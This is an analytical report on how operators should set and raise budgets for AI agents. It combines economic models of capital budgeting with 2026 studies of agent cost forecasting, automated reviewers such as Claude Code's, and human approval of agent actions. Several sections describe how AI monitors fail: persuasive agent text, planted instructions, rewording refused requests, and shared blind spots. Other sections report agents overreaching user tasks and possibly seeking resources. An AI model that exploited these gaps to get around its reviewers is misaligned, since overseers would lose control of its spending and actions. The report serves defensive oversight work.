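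A strict refusal to raise limits saves money only if it stops people from starting poor jobs. Agents mostly work on what users assign, so the policy has to influence the users. If it influences nobody, it raises the loss on each poor job from 50 dollars to 100. With these figures, the policy has to prevent more than half of the poor jobs before it saves any money.

Refusing further funding also eliminates good jobs that take a long time. Dewatripont and Maskin add a very profitable kind of project that needs two periods and looks exactly like a poor one halfway through. Suppose it costs 200 dollars and returns 400. If banks refuse to pay for a second period, capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects that gain 30 dollars over slow ones that gain 200. The only unfinished projects left are then poor ones, which justifies the banks' suspicion. An economy can get stuck in this state even when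 nearly all entrepreneurs are capable.

To see when it is better to put up with the poor projects, let a be the share of entrepreneurs who are capable, and keep the value of a finished poor project at 150 dollars. Paying for second periods is better overall if

200a − 50(1 − a) > 30a,

which holds when a is above about 23%. An agent halfway through a long software migration may look much like an agent in a loop. An operator who never raises limits avoids paying for the loop twice, but users will learn to give agents only short tasks.

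Who decides also affects how soft the budget is. Maskin describes a model by Li in which a project continues if either the bank or the entrepreneur wants it to. Suppose finishing a job costs the company another 100 dollars and brings in only 80, but saves the user trouble they value at 30 dollars. The user would continue the job even though the company would stop it. Copilot's session limits can create this situation when an employer pays the bill, because the person who wants the task finished is also the one who resets the limit.

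### Harris and Raviv's spending limits

A funder has options between always paying and never paying. *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) models a company whose headquarters gives a division manager money for a project. The manager likes running a larger division and so wants to spend too much. Only the manager knows how productive the project is, but headquarters can pay for an audit to find out.

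In the model in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018), the best procedure starts with a spending limit. The manager can spend freely up to the limit, and can get more by asking for it and accepting the risk of an audit. An agent's limit goes up by a similar process, with a careful reading in place of the audit.

Harris and Raviv find that even the best procedure gives the most productive projects too little money and the least productive ones too much. A small example shows why a company might accept both errors. Suppose a project needs either 1,000 or 1,400 dollars, and its manager must request the larger amount. A manager who needs 1,000 but requests 1,400 gains 400, and loses the equivalent of 1,000 if an audit exposes the lie. Headquarters then has to audit 40% of requests to make lying unprofitable. If it instead grants 1,050 without a request and 1,350 with one, a false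 request gains only 300, and auditing 30% is enough. Each project gets 50 dollars too much or too little, but headquarters does a quarter fewer audits. An approver who trims a sound request slightly, or sets the starting limit a little high, may therefore be reducing the need for checks and not just being careless.

That model covers a single project. In Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, the manager decides more without investigation when investigations are expensive, which works because the manager's preferences are similar to those of headquarters. A ratchet needs a longer series of requests, and Malenko's own model has one. Projects arrive at random over an unlimited period, and only the manager sees them arrive or knows how good they are. Under the model's assumptions, headquarters does best with these rules:

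- The manager gets a spending account, which headquarters refills at a set rate, and pays for small projects out of it without asking.
- The manager passes any project above a set size to headquarters, which audits it. If the audit confirms that the project deserves the money, headquarters pays for all of it and leaves the account alone. If not, it punishes the manager.

The account discourages waste because money spent today can't be spent later. Only large projects are worth auditing, because an audit costs the same for any project, while the harm from drawing down the account grows with the amount spent. Auditing nothing until the account runs out would be a mistake, and software does roughly that when it asks for human approval only at the limit.

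These rules also prevent both ways a ratchet could arise. Splitting a large project into small ones doesn't help the manager, because every piece comes out of the same account, and an approved project doesn't raise the baseline for the next one. If the research agent had an account that refilled by 1,000 dollars a week and a threshold of 500, an approver could grant 2,000 dollars for a large data set, and the agent would still get 1,000 the following week. Every approval would be a temporary increase in the agent's limit.

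### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Malenko cites surveys in which most finance chiefs say that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and that these managers prefer large divisions. Neither finding is about AI agents.

An agent knows things that the approver doesn't, such as what it tried in the last hour. But the manager in the model knows what the project needs, whereas an agent stuck in a loop may not know that it is in one. Auditing for honesty won't catch a sincere mistake, so the approver also has to check the agent's forecast of what it needs.

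It is also uncertain whether agents want more money than their work requires. Training agents to finish tasks may make them seek more resources than the company would choose to spend, and an agent with aims of its own could want more for other reasons. An agent with neither motive can still overspend by mistake. The manager in the model is more like the person who assigned the work than like the agent, because that person often does want the work finished at the company's expense.

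Audits may work better for agents than for managers. In Malenko's basic model, an audit always reveals the truth, and software that records every call and purchase can bring real audits closer to that. An operator may also find it easier to commit to the threshold and the refill rate, because it can write both into code. But punishing an agent is as hard as in the earlier auditing models. The spending account is also a weaker restraint on an agent than on a manager, because an agent that starts each task afresh may have no stake in next month's projects.

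*On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux, 2005) models a headquarters that approves a project only if the manager puts enough effort into arguing for it, for example by preparing presentations and financial analyses. Although this work may be useless in itself, it screens out weak projects, because managers get more personal benefit from good ones and won't argue for a project if the benefit to them doesn't justify the effort. The required effort also gives managers a reason to find out whether a project is good before they start arguing for it.

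Raising the hurdle doesn't always give managers more reason to investigate their projects. In Laux's model, that reason is strongest when the effort of applying equals the gain they expect from an average project. Above that point, managers who know nothing about their project don't apply, so they have less reason to find out more.

An AI agent can write a ten-page justification for a few cents, and it gives up nothing that would count as a sacrifice in the model. A long and polished request from an agent is therefore much weaker evidence of the work's value than one from a manager who gave up a weekend to write it. The same is true when a person has an AI model write the justification. An operator could restore some of the cost by charging each request to the team's budget, but this would also discourage sound requests.

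### Telling a ratchet from justified growth

A limit that has risen a long way isn't necessarily too high. If the research agent spent 1,000 dollars a week covering one market and now spends 12,000 covering twelve, its cost per market hasn't changed. A company may also start a new agent on a deliberately low limit and raise it as results come in. In an extension of Malenko's model, headquarters can observe how projects turn out, and the rate at which it refills the account depends on the manager's past performance. Good results on small jobs are evidence about large ones too, though weaker.

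A good way to judge a limit that rose by small steps is to ask whether someone who knows what the company knows now, but who had never seen the old limits, would grant today's limit for the present work. If so, the small steps led to a sensible limit. This is a better question than whether anyone would have granted it at the start, because the approver knew less then.

One way to tell growth of this kind from a ratchet is to see whether limits come down when the need does. If the agent drops from twelve markets to two and its limit stays at 12,000 dollars, the limit no longer matches the work. An operator can list the limits of teams whose projects have ended or shrunk and count how many have been lowered.

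The other question is whether anyone compares the total increase with the original purpose. For the research agent, this means comparing the whole increase from 1,000 dollars with the research the company wanted and what it got. For a half-finished job, the comparison may not change the current decision, since paying the last 100 dollars for something worth 150 is still correct. But it shows that the job cost 200 dollars in total, which is a reason not to start another like it.

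Spending figures alone can't show whether an agent needs a higher limit, because raising the limit can cause higher spending. An agent that searches more widely or retries more often whenever it has money left will use up each increase and appear to need the next. The operator has to compare the limit with something the agent produces, such as reports that people used or faults it fixed. If the limit has grown twelvefold and the useful output has doubled, each unit of output may now cost up to six times as much as before.

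## Tests of AI systems as requesters and as supervisors

A request for a higher limit depends on a forecast of how much more the job will need. In most of the economic models, the requester knows this amount and may hide it, but tests suggest that AI agents often misjudge it. If the approver is also an AI system, the limit depends on whether that system detects the error and whether it is stricter than a person.

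### How well agents forecast their own needs

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models worked in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required document searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space.

Each agent first did its task without a budget while the researchers logged every step and its cost. They then showed the same model the log up to each turn and told it the budget for the whole task. The model had to give a range for the remaining cost, or answer "impossible" if it expected the agent not to finish within the budget. The researchers could check every answer because the full log showed what the agent went on to spend.

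In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Even in successful runs, the forecast ranges often missed the actual resource use. The best combination, Gemini in the warehouse, gave ranges that contained the actual figure 50% of the time. On software repairs, the five models' ranges contained it between 6.5% and 44% of the time. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at forecasting. Opus repaired the most software, but GPT-5.2 gave the best ranges.

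In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Most changed their answer to "impossible" only in the last fifth of the run, when an agent may be about to ask for more. "Impossible" meant only that the agent couldn't finish within the existing budget, which is obvious when little of it is left. An approver needs to know whether the agent would finish if it had more money, which Lin and colleagues didn't ask.

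The answers were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the share of successful runs by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator could therefore ask an agent at several points before the limit whether it still expects to finish, and show the approver those answers with the request.

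Training on the puzzle raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a run could succeed from 25.5% to about 90%, but the ranges it predicted still missed the amount actually needed more than half the time. In further experiments, models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score when tested on another.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same job. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When the models forecast their own use before starting, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight tended to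 underestimate.

A human approver can't easily correct such a forecast by judging how hard the job looks. Of the problems that software experts estimated would take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. The agent's log may be a better guide. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs were hardly more likely to succeed than moderately priced ones, and that agents in the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An approver could look for this repetition before raising the limit.

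The models underestimated input tokens most. A 5,000-token file that stays in the context for 40 further calls can add 200,000 tokens to the bill, because the operator pays for the file on every call. An agent that counts the file only once will forecast far too few tokens.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a statistical forecaster that accounts for this repeated cost. It learns from finished runs and updates its forecast after every call. They compared it with agents' own forecasts on tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out many times. Both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time. At the start of a task, the agents' ranges contained the true cost 52.7% of the time, while the forecaster's did so 82% of the time.

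The forecaster's best estimate was more useful later in a run. On software repairs with GPT-5.4, its average error at the start was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecast. Once work was under way, the average errors were 80,000 and 126,000. Agents usually request increases in the middle of a job, so an outside forecast could help an approver if the operator has records of similar jobs. The commercial models in these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may forecast better.

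A higher limit also doesn't make an agent choose better, and it can raise spending on tasks that don't need it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave agents a budget that they could spend on an expensive research tool, among other things. On 115 questions that needed the tool, GPT-5.4 used it once when it had just enough budget and three times when it had almost twice as much. On easier questions that didn't need the tool, Gemini used it in 1.4% of cases on a tight budget and 19.4% on a loose one.

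### How honest errors lead to repeated requests

An agent that always underestimates its costs will ask for too little, run out and ask again. Suppose the research agent has a limit of 1,000 dollars, 800 dollars less than its job will cost. Each time it runs out, it asks for half of what it still needs, and the approver grants the request.

| Request | Limit before | Amount requested | Rise over current limit | Still short afterwards |
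|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $400 | 40% | $400 |
| 2 | $1,400 | $200 | 14% | $200 |
| 3 | $1,600 | $100 | 6% | $100 |
| 4 | $1,700 | $50 | 3% | $50 |
| 5 | $1,750 | $25 | 1.4% | $25 |

After five requests, the agent has received 775 dollars and still hasn't finished. If it asked for 80% of what it still needed each time, it would be within 7 dollars of the full amount after three requests. In general, an agent that starts D dollars short and asks for a share s of what it still needs each time is short by D × (1 − s)ⁿ after n requests.

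An approver may never look closely at this series, because none of the five requests exceeds the 625-dollar mark from the earlier reading example, though a single request for 800 dollars would. If each increase stays in effect, the weekly limit also ends up at 1,775 dollars for a job that the agent does once.

An approver who sees the whole series of requests can decide better than one who sees each request alone. If a request for 400 dollars is followed by one for 200, and later requests keep halving, the total will be 400 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 800 dollars. The approver can then decide on the full 800 after two requests instead of five. Real errors are less regular, so this estimate is rough. No published test appears to have measured what share of its need an agent requests, and the figure of one half is an assumption.

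A program can also discourage repeated requests by making each one more expensive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes this for agents that ask for temporary extra permissions. Each permission uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and a program multiplies its cost by

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−(time since each earlier request) / T).

Each earlier request, even one the program refused, adds λ to the multiplier, and this addition halves every period T. When an otherwise acceptable request costs more than the budget can support, the program passes it to the agent's owner.

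For the five requests above, with λ = 1 and almost no time between them, the multipliers would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The agent would be charged 1,425 units for 775 dollars, but only 800 units if it asked for 800 dollars at once. The rule therefore gives an agent a reason to request the full amount at once. It doesn't distinguish an honest underestimate from a loop, and an agent that forecasts badly may still incur the higher charge, although the owner then hears about the requests sooner.

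### An AI manager that granted most requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that an AI agent ran in the company's offices. In the first phase, the agent lost money, partly because it gave staff discounts and free items when they asked. For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent, called the "CEO", to manage the first. Its jobs included stopping these discounts and giveaways.

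The manager refused more than a hundred of the shop agent's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it granted about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. The number of refusals alone would have made it look strict. These weren't requests for higher limits, and Anthropic didn't report which were justified, so the share of unjustified requests that the manager refused is unknown.

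Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. A supervisor system that refuses higher token limits could similarly let spending shift to purchases or new subagents, so an operator should judge the supervisor by total spending.

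Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which made them treat business decisions as favours to a friend. A fixed procedure worked better than the manager. After the company instructed the shop agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, the agent's quotes became more realistic. An operator could similarly require an agent to look up the cost of similar finished jobs before it requests an increase.

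AI systems can be stricter than people. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's decisions about which permissions agents needed with human decisions on the same cases. Measured against the human decisions, the model granted too much in 1.3% of cases and too little in 8.1%. After reviewers settled the disagreements, the figures fell to 0.2% and 4.4%, so some of the apparent errors were human errors. The model may have been stricter than the manager in the shop because it labelled written cases, while the manager dealt with an agent that kept asking.

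An AI judge's accuracy also depends on the model. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, compared two AI judges with a program that read the record of each transfer. Grok 4.6 recognised 99.1% of the transfers that the agents weren't allowed to make, and Mistral Medium 3.5 recognised 64.4%. A program is the safer judge when a fixed rule can settle the question, such as whether a payment exceeds a cap. Deciding whether a job deserves another 400 dollars usually takes more judgement.

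### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

The best-documented supervisor system in wide use is the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which decides on single actions rather than budgets. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review because they are harmless or easy to reverse. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and the launch of new subagents unless a narrow rule already allows them.

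The review has two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, it reasons through the same action before deciding. Anthropic ran both stages on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true share that gets through both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

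The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes the results of commands because they might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the reviewer did worse on the overreaching actions.

An operator could design a supervisor system for budgets in the same way, showing it the user's task and the spending log but not the agent's argument for more money. This loses little, because such arguments are weak evidence. The supervisor would then have to forecast the remaining cost itself.

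In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with budgets, by treating an instruction to finish a migration as agreement to any price, or last week's approval of one increase as approval of the next.

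A subagent receives its instructions from another agent, but to a reviewer they look like the user's, which makes it harder to tell what the user agreed to. Claude Code therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over. A supervisor that decides a subagent's budget would also need to see the user's original request.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. If the reviewer's server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic's product manual.

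The limit on blocks matters because every new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the reviewer can see the agent's earlier commands. A supervisor system for budgets would still need a similar rule, or an agent could reword a refused request until it was approved.

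### Results from real use

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared real sessions in which the reviewer made the decisions with sessions in which users did. It found that 2.4% of the automated sessions and 6.3% of the manual ones involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The automated sessions also had lower rates of harm at every other severity level the company checked.

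Anthropic makes the product and ran the comparison, and an AI model graded the sessions. The sample included only sessions that the company's safety software had already flagged, from accounts that share their data, so the percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions. The comparison would also be misleading if the software flagged one kind of session more readily than the other. For example, it might flag a session because the reviewer had blocked something, which would add many harmless sessions to the automated group. If it flagged automated sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both kinds would have the same rate of serious harm overall.

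Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. Anthropic's controlled test with 1,053 people, covered in the next section, avoids these selection problems. Outside researchers, including Ji, Li and colleagues in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), have also tested the reviewer with ambiguous requests and deliberate attacks, and some harmful actions still get through.

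### What a reviewer can't see in a request

A reviewer that reads only a command can't detect harm hidden in the program the command starts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

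With Claude Code's automatic mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent model ran with no approval step. Wu and colleagues used models from other companies as both agent and reviewer, so the result reflects the design more than Anthropic's own reviewer. They then replaced the reviewer with one that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and checks what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and this reviewer blocked only 2% of the matching safe tasks.

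Telling a reviewer to be stricter doesn't solve this problem. In a related test, a reviewer that read the whole conversation but did not see the effects of actions still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks.

Requests for an increase can also look identical, since an agent stuck in a loop can get the same projection as one doing real work. A supervisor system that reads only the requests must grant both or refuse both. It can't approve the next 400 dollars as a trial and then undo the spending, but it can check what the last 400 dollars produced, such as finished reports or software that now passes its tests.

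Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what a command has changed and lets it undo the damage. The agent undid the damage in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 36 tasks (35.3%) still ended in harm. This suggests that someone other than the requester should judge the evidence.

### Shared errors

A second AI system adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent and its supervisor system each miss 30% of the loops the agent gets into. If their errors are independent, 9% of loops go unnoticed by both. If they always miss the same loops, 30% go unnoticed, and the supervisor catches none that the agent missed.

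The shop agent and its manager in Project Vend ran on the same model, and Anthropic reports that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. A staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The experiment by Lin and colleagues can also serve as a test of a model supervising an agent that runs on the same model. The model read the log of a run and judged whether the agent would finish, which is much of what a supervisor system would do with a request to raise a limit. It overestimated the chances that failing runs would finish until late in those runs.

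Using a different model as the supervisor should help, but probably less than operators might hope. All five models in the test erred in the same direction, so a supervisor from another company may also believe a forecast that is too low. A statistical forecast from past jobs is more independent, because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Claude Code uses a separate model as its reviewer by default, but Anthropic notes that if this model is unavailable, the software may use the one already doing the work. An operator that relies on having two different models should check for this.

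A supervisor system can also pass doubtful requests to a person, but models differ in how readily they do so. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how sure a model had to be before it decided a case itself. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between two sizes of GPT-5 and by 25 between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and neither size nor design predicted which models would pass on more cases. Telling the models what errors and human reviews cost, and giving them time to reason, made their choices nearly optimal. If an operator upgrades its supervisor system without such instructions, people may suddenly receive far more requests, or hardly any.

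## Experiments with people approving AI agents' actions

When a supervisor system can't decide on a request, passing it to a person helps only if the person can catch the bad ones. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people caught AI agents' actions that the researchers counted as harmful or unwanted. The participants didn't know which actions these were. They caught between 14% and 76% of them, depending on the study and on what they saw. All of the requests were permission prompts for single actions, so none of the results applies directly to a request for a higher limit.

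### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring their approvals.

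Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer described in the previous section blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused 143 commands, and the reviewer blocked 137 of these. The reviewer also blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Another 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If the errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. A person who checks what this reviewer lets through would add very little, at least without being told which cases are doubtful.

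The artificial workspace could bias the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than people protecting a real project. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so some of the 143 refusals could have been random.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces, calls them paid developers. This matters because someone who can't tell what a command does has no good reason to refuse it.

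Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default, where it also reported that business users of automated review ship about 25% more code changes. The company therefore had a commercial reason to want people to do badly. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Willison, a software developer who often writes about AI agent security, accepted that constant prompts don't make people safe, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11%.

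### Whether fatigue caused the decline

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise as dangerous.

The strength of the evidence for a decline depends on how many testers reached 50 prompts, which Anthropic doesn't report. If only 20 did, then 5% is a single refusal. A rate of 17% would predict three or four, but would still produce one or none by chance about one time in eight. If 100 did, a rate of 17% would produce five or fewer refusals less than one time in a thousand.

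Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the earlier and later catch rates come from different people. The decline doesn't show that scrutiny fell during a session unless the timing of each tester's command was random, and Anthropic doesn't say that it was. Testers who read every prompt may have got through fewer prompts. Suppose that 30% of testers are careful and always catch 45% of dangerous commands, while the rest always catch 5%. The catch rate early in a session is then 17%. If only the quick testers reach 50 prompts, the later rate is 5%, although nobody's scrutiny has changed.

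Even with random timing, fatigue would be only one possible explanation. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good evidence that fewer than about 6% are dangerous, and may sensibly read less. Testers deep in a task may also be more eager to finish it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Habituation at the Gate*, and considered justified trust, workload and habit as explanations for why 400 reviewers approved more agent-written code over time.

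In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the maker of a browser game analyses 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end. This happened in both short and long sessions, so the number of prompts can't fully explain the decline. The maker suggests that players rushed as time ran out.

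The decline explains few of the misses in Anthropic's test. If all the testers had kept the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The early rate was already below the 20% at which Turan's assumed fatigue curve levels off. Shorter sessions alone would therefore prevent few of the misses.

### Small purchases that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested everyday errands instead of code. In the study, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and follow-up work. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these seven "overreach" and compared three ways of controlling them:

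- In the per-action group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the automated-review group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 people.
- In the standing-rules group, 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Software then applied their rules.

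The per-action group blocked 60% of the overreach, the automated-review group 54% and the standing-rules group 40%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25 points.

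Standing rules had so little effect because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

When prompted, the standing-rules group approved 67% of overreach actions, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Selection could explain part of this, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. But counting the actions that the rules decided automatically, 60% of all overreach still went ahead in the standing-rules group, so selection can't explain most of the gap. People who had set rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions, though the study can't show this. All three groups reported feeling in control.

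Spending is the category closest to a budget request, and 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it. The assistant proposed two purchases that the user hadn't requested:

| Purchase | Approved, per-action group | Approved, automated-review group | Approved, standing-rules group (prompts shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

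The per-action group refused two thirds of these purchases, while the standing-rules group refused 39% of those it saw. The day's largest payment was $35 for an airport ride the user had requested. A rule that flagged payments above $30 would have stopped the ride but neither unrequested purchase. The size of an increase request is a similarly poor sign of whether the agent needs the money.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the per-action group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might well welcome it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

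Some approvals contradicted the answers people had given to questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts involved a kind of overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never commit, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details. An approver might likewise rule out extra spending in advance and then allow it when an agent asks in the middle of a job.

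No real money was at stake, and the task took about eleven minutes. People would probably refuse more often if the money were their own. But many people who approve requests for higher limits spend their employer's money, so the low stakes may be more realistic than they seem.

### What history and combined effects add

An approver can also miss a bad request because the evidence against it isn't in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem shows only in the agent's earlier actions.

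They tested four interfaces with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
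| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues call the last interface the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In the invoice example, it shows the approver that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. It links this statement to the supporting log entries, but leaves the approver to decide whether the action breaks the user's instructions.

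Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in the full log. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the full log than with the short description, a larger difference than chance would easily produce with groups of this size. The summary's own effect is much less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. It also lowered approvals of sound requests by 1.7 points, with an interval that again includes no effect. It saved people about five seconds per decision.

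If the summary works by connecting earlier steps, it should help most with violations that people can spot only from the history. For those, unsafe approvals fell from 29 to 22 of 80, or about 9 percentage points. For violations visible in the request itself, they fell from 10 to 7 of 40, or 7.5 percentage points. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface. These samples are too small to settle how the summary works.

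A summary can also mislead. In user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long logs of an agent's actions, and summaries shortened the logs but could hide errors. The volunteers who used the ledger always saw correct summaries. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations, so an approver in real use would sometimes see no warning of a violation. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong summaries.

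The combined effect of requests to raise a limit is easier to calculate. In the earlier example of repeated requests, the research agent's fourth request was to raise its limit of 1,700 dollars by 50 dollars, or 3%. A summary could add that the limit started at 1,000 dollars and that the agent first asked for only 400 more. Software can calculate the total increase correctly every time, but the total doesn't show whether the work is worth the money.

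Giving approvers more information is also harder to justify when bad requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and that people perform as they did in this study. With the full log instead of the short description, approvers would catch about two more bad requests, but they would spend about six more hours reading and refuse about 41 more sound requests. If their time costs 60 dollars an hour, the extra reading is worth the money only if a bad request loses more than about 165 dollars, even before counting the refused sound requests.

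### Why the catch rates differ

| Study and condition | Share of bad requests among those people decided | Catch rate | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, after automated review | 70% | 54% | About 11% |
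| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | 66% | Varied by command |

Players of the browser game caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. The testers had the lowest catch rate even though the commands they saw should have been the easiest to recognise, so the difficulty of the commands is unlikely to explain the gap.

Rarity is one likely cause. People miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that real targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport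 baggage checks. Training doesn't remove the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

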